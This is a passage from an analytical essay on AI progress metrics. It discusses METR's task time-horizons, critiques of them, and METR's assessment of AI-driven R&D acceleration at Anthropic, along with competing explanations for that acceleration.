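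METR's tasks are also less messy than a researcher's requests. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that METR's original tasks had an average "messiness" of 3.2 out of 16 and that none scored above 8. METR would score writing a good research paper between 9 and 15.

Requests that no agent could fulfil shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail because they are ambiguous or a tool is broken. The agent must then succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its success falls with task length as slowly as OpenAI's October figures suggest, this cuts its 80% horizon to about an eighth, but reduces its 50% horizon by less than half. Naam allowed for such requests and reports that the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusions much. Still, a small mistake about how many requests were impossible would change the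 80% horizon a lot.

The inferred increase is also uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which is 4.8 doublings at five points each, or a 28-fold increase. If a doubling now takes six points, the increase is only 16-fold. METR can't easily check which figure is right because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate chosen. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives these rough horizons:

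| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

Over the same seven months, METR's 131-day doubling time would give about 3.1-fold growth. At 80% success, the agents fell well behind that rate, as Naam says, but at 50% they nearly kept up. They seem to have improved a great deal on long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones. But the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so Naam's finer-grained comparison is better evidence at that level.

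The changing mix of tasks at OpenAI could also have distorted this growth. A four-month doubling time predicts only one doubling between June and October. If the agents' real horizon hadn't grown at all, the gap would have widened by a factor of two, and a moderate change in the mix could hide or falsely create a difference that large.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Naam, but METR had already accepted much of the criticism. In the title of METR's update, published the same day as Naam's essay, Kinniment and colleagues state that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Naam's figures are a strong reason not to tell an employer that an agent with a nine-hour horizon can be left alone for a day's work. They are weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow, because the share of three-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled in seven months.

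### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a capability trend so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks between August and October. METR interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but didn't pay it.

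METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This fits its overall judgment that the pace of progress had doubled, though that judgment covers only well-specified tasks.

Part of the evidence came from models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier reported a speedup of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

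The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first explanation is correct, some of the apparent acceleration is not real. The 1.9 estimate also depends on the assumed curve, because it compares distances on the index.

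In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 replot METR's graph with different selections of models. The data also fitted a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argues against a jump alone, but this version combines a jump with a steeper slope. Forecasts depend on how much of the rise came from each, because only the steeper slope would continue. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, slopes of 1.63 and 1.9 times that would add about 24 and 29 points in the next year. At five points per doubling, the first would make horizons about 30 times longer and the second about 52 times.

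METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which would exaggerate the acceleration. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated growth in models' practical effects.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and, according to METR, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes would be commercially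 harmful and give others a "roadmap" for going faster.

That reason is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But the public has to trust METR's judgment more than METR thinks ideal, and even researchers who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

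### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that Anthropic didn't simply increase the computing power for training faster than before. Staff who used the newest internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them quickly and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company.

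Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's conclusion and works out what it would imply. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Capability grows through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to:

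√(labour × experiment computing)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, making this two to three times as large requires four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the speedup needed today is perhaps ten times. This is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but the agreement is weak evidence if the staff were guessing.

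Experiment computing may not have stayed the same, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a similar formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

If only labour increases, it must grow 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If experiment computing grows at the same rate as labour, both need only double, and labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Any new human staff would lower AI's share further. Tadepalli's own estimate is below 50%. The argument doesn't depend on these exact exponents.

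METR's finding about training doesn't resolve this, because training a finished model uses separate computing power from testing research ideas. But dividing the credit is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought extra computers only because AI agents could design enough experiments to use them, AI caused the purchase, even though the computers also contributed to the progress. A regulator deciding whether to limit computing for experiments would still want to count its contribution separately, since progress would slow without it.

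nostalgebraist suggests an explanation that needs much less help from AI. OpenAI's speedup in 2024 came when it began training models on a large scale to reason, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 could come from the same change in training, adopted later. Each company would have sped up once, and the industry's frontier wouldn't have sped up twice. This fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 when it includes all developers, and also its worry that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. It doesn't explain the redacted evidence that persuaded METR of AI's role, which nostalgebraist couldn't see either.

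These explanations predict different trends for 2027. OpenAI's line was roughly straight after its speedup in 2024, so if Anthropic's acceleration came from the same change in training, Anthropic's line should stay near its present slope. If AI is doing most of the work of improving AI, each better model should speed up the next, and the line should keep getting steeper unless new ideas become harder to find at the same pace. A few more releases would help distinguish these explanations, as long as Anthropic keeps the benchmarks and the spending per task the same.
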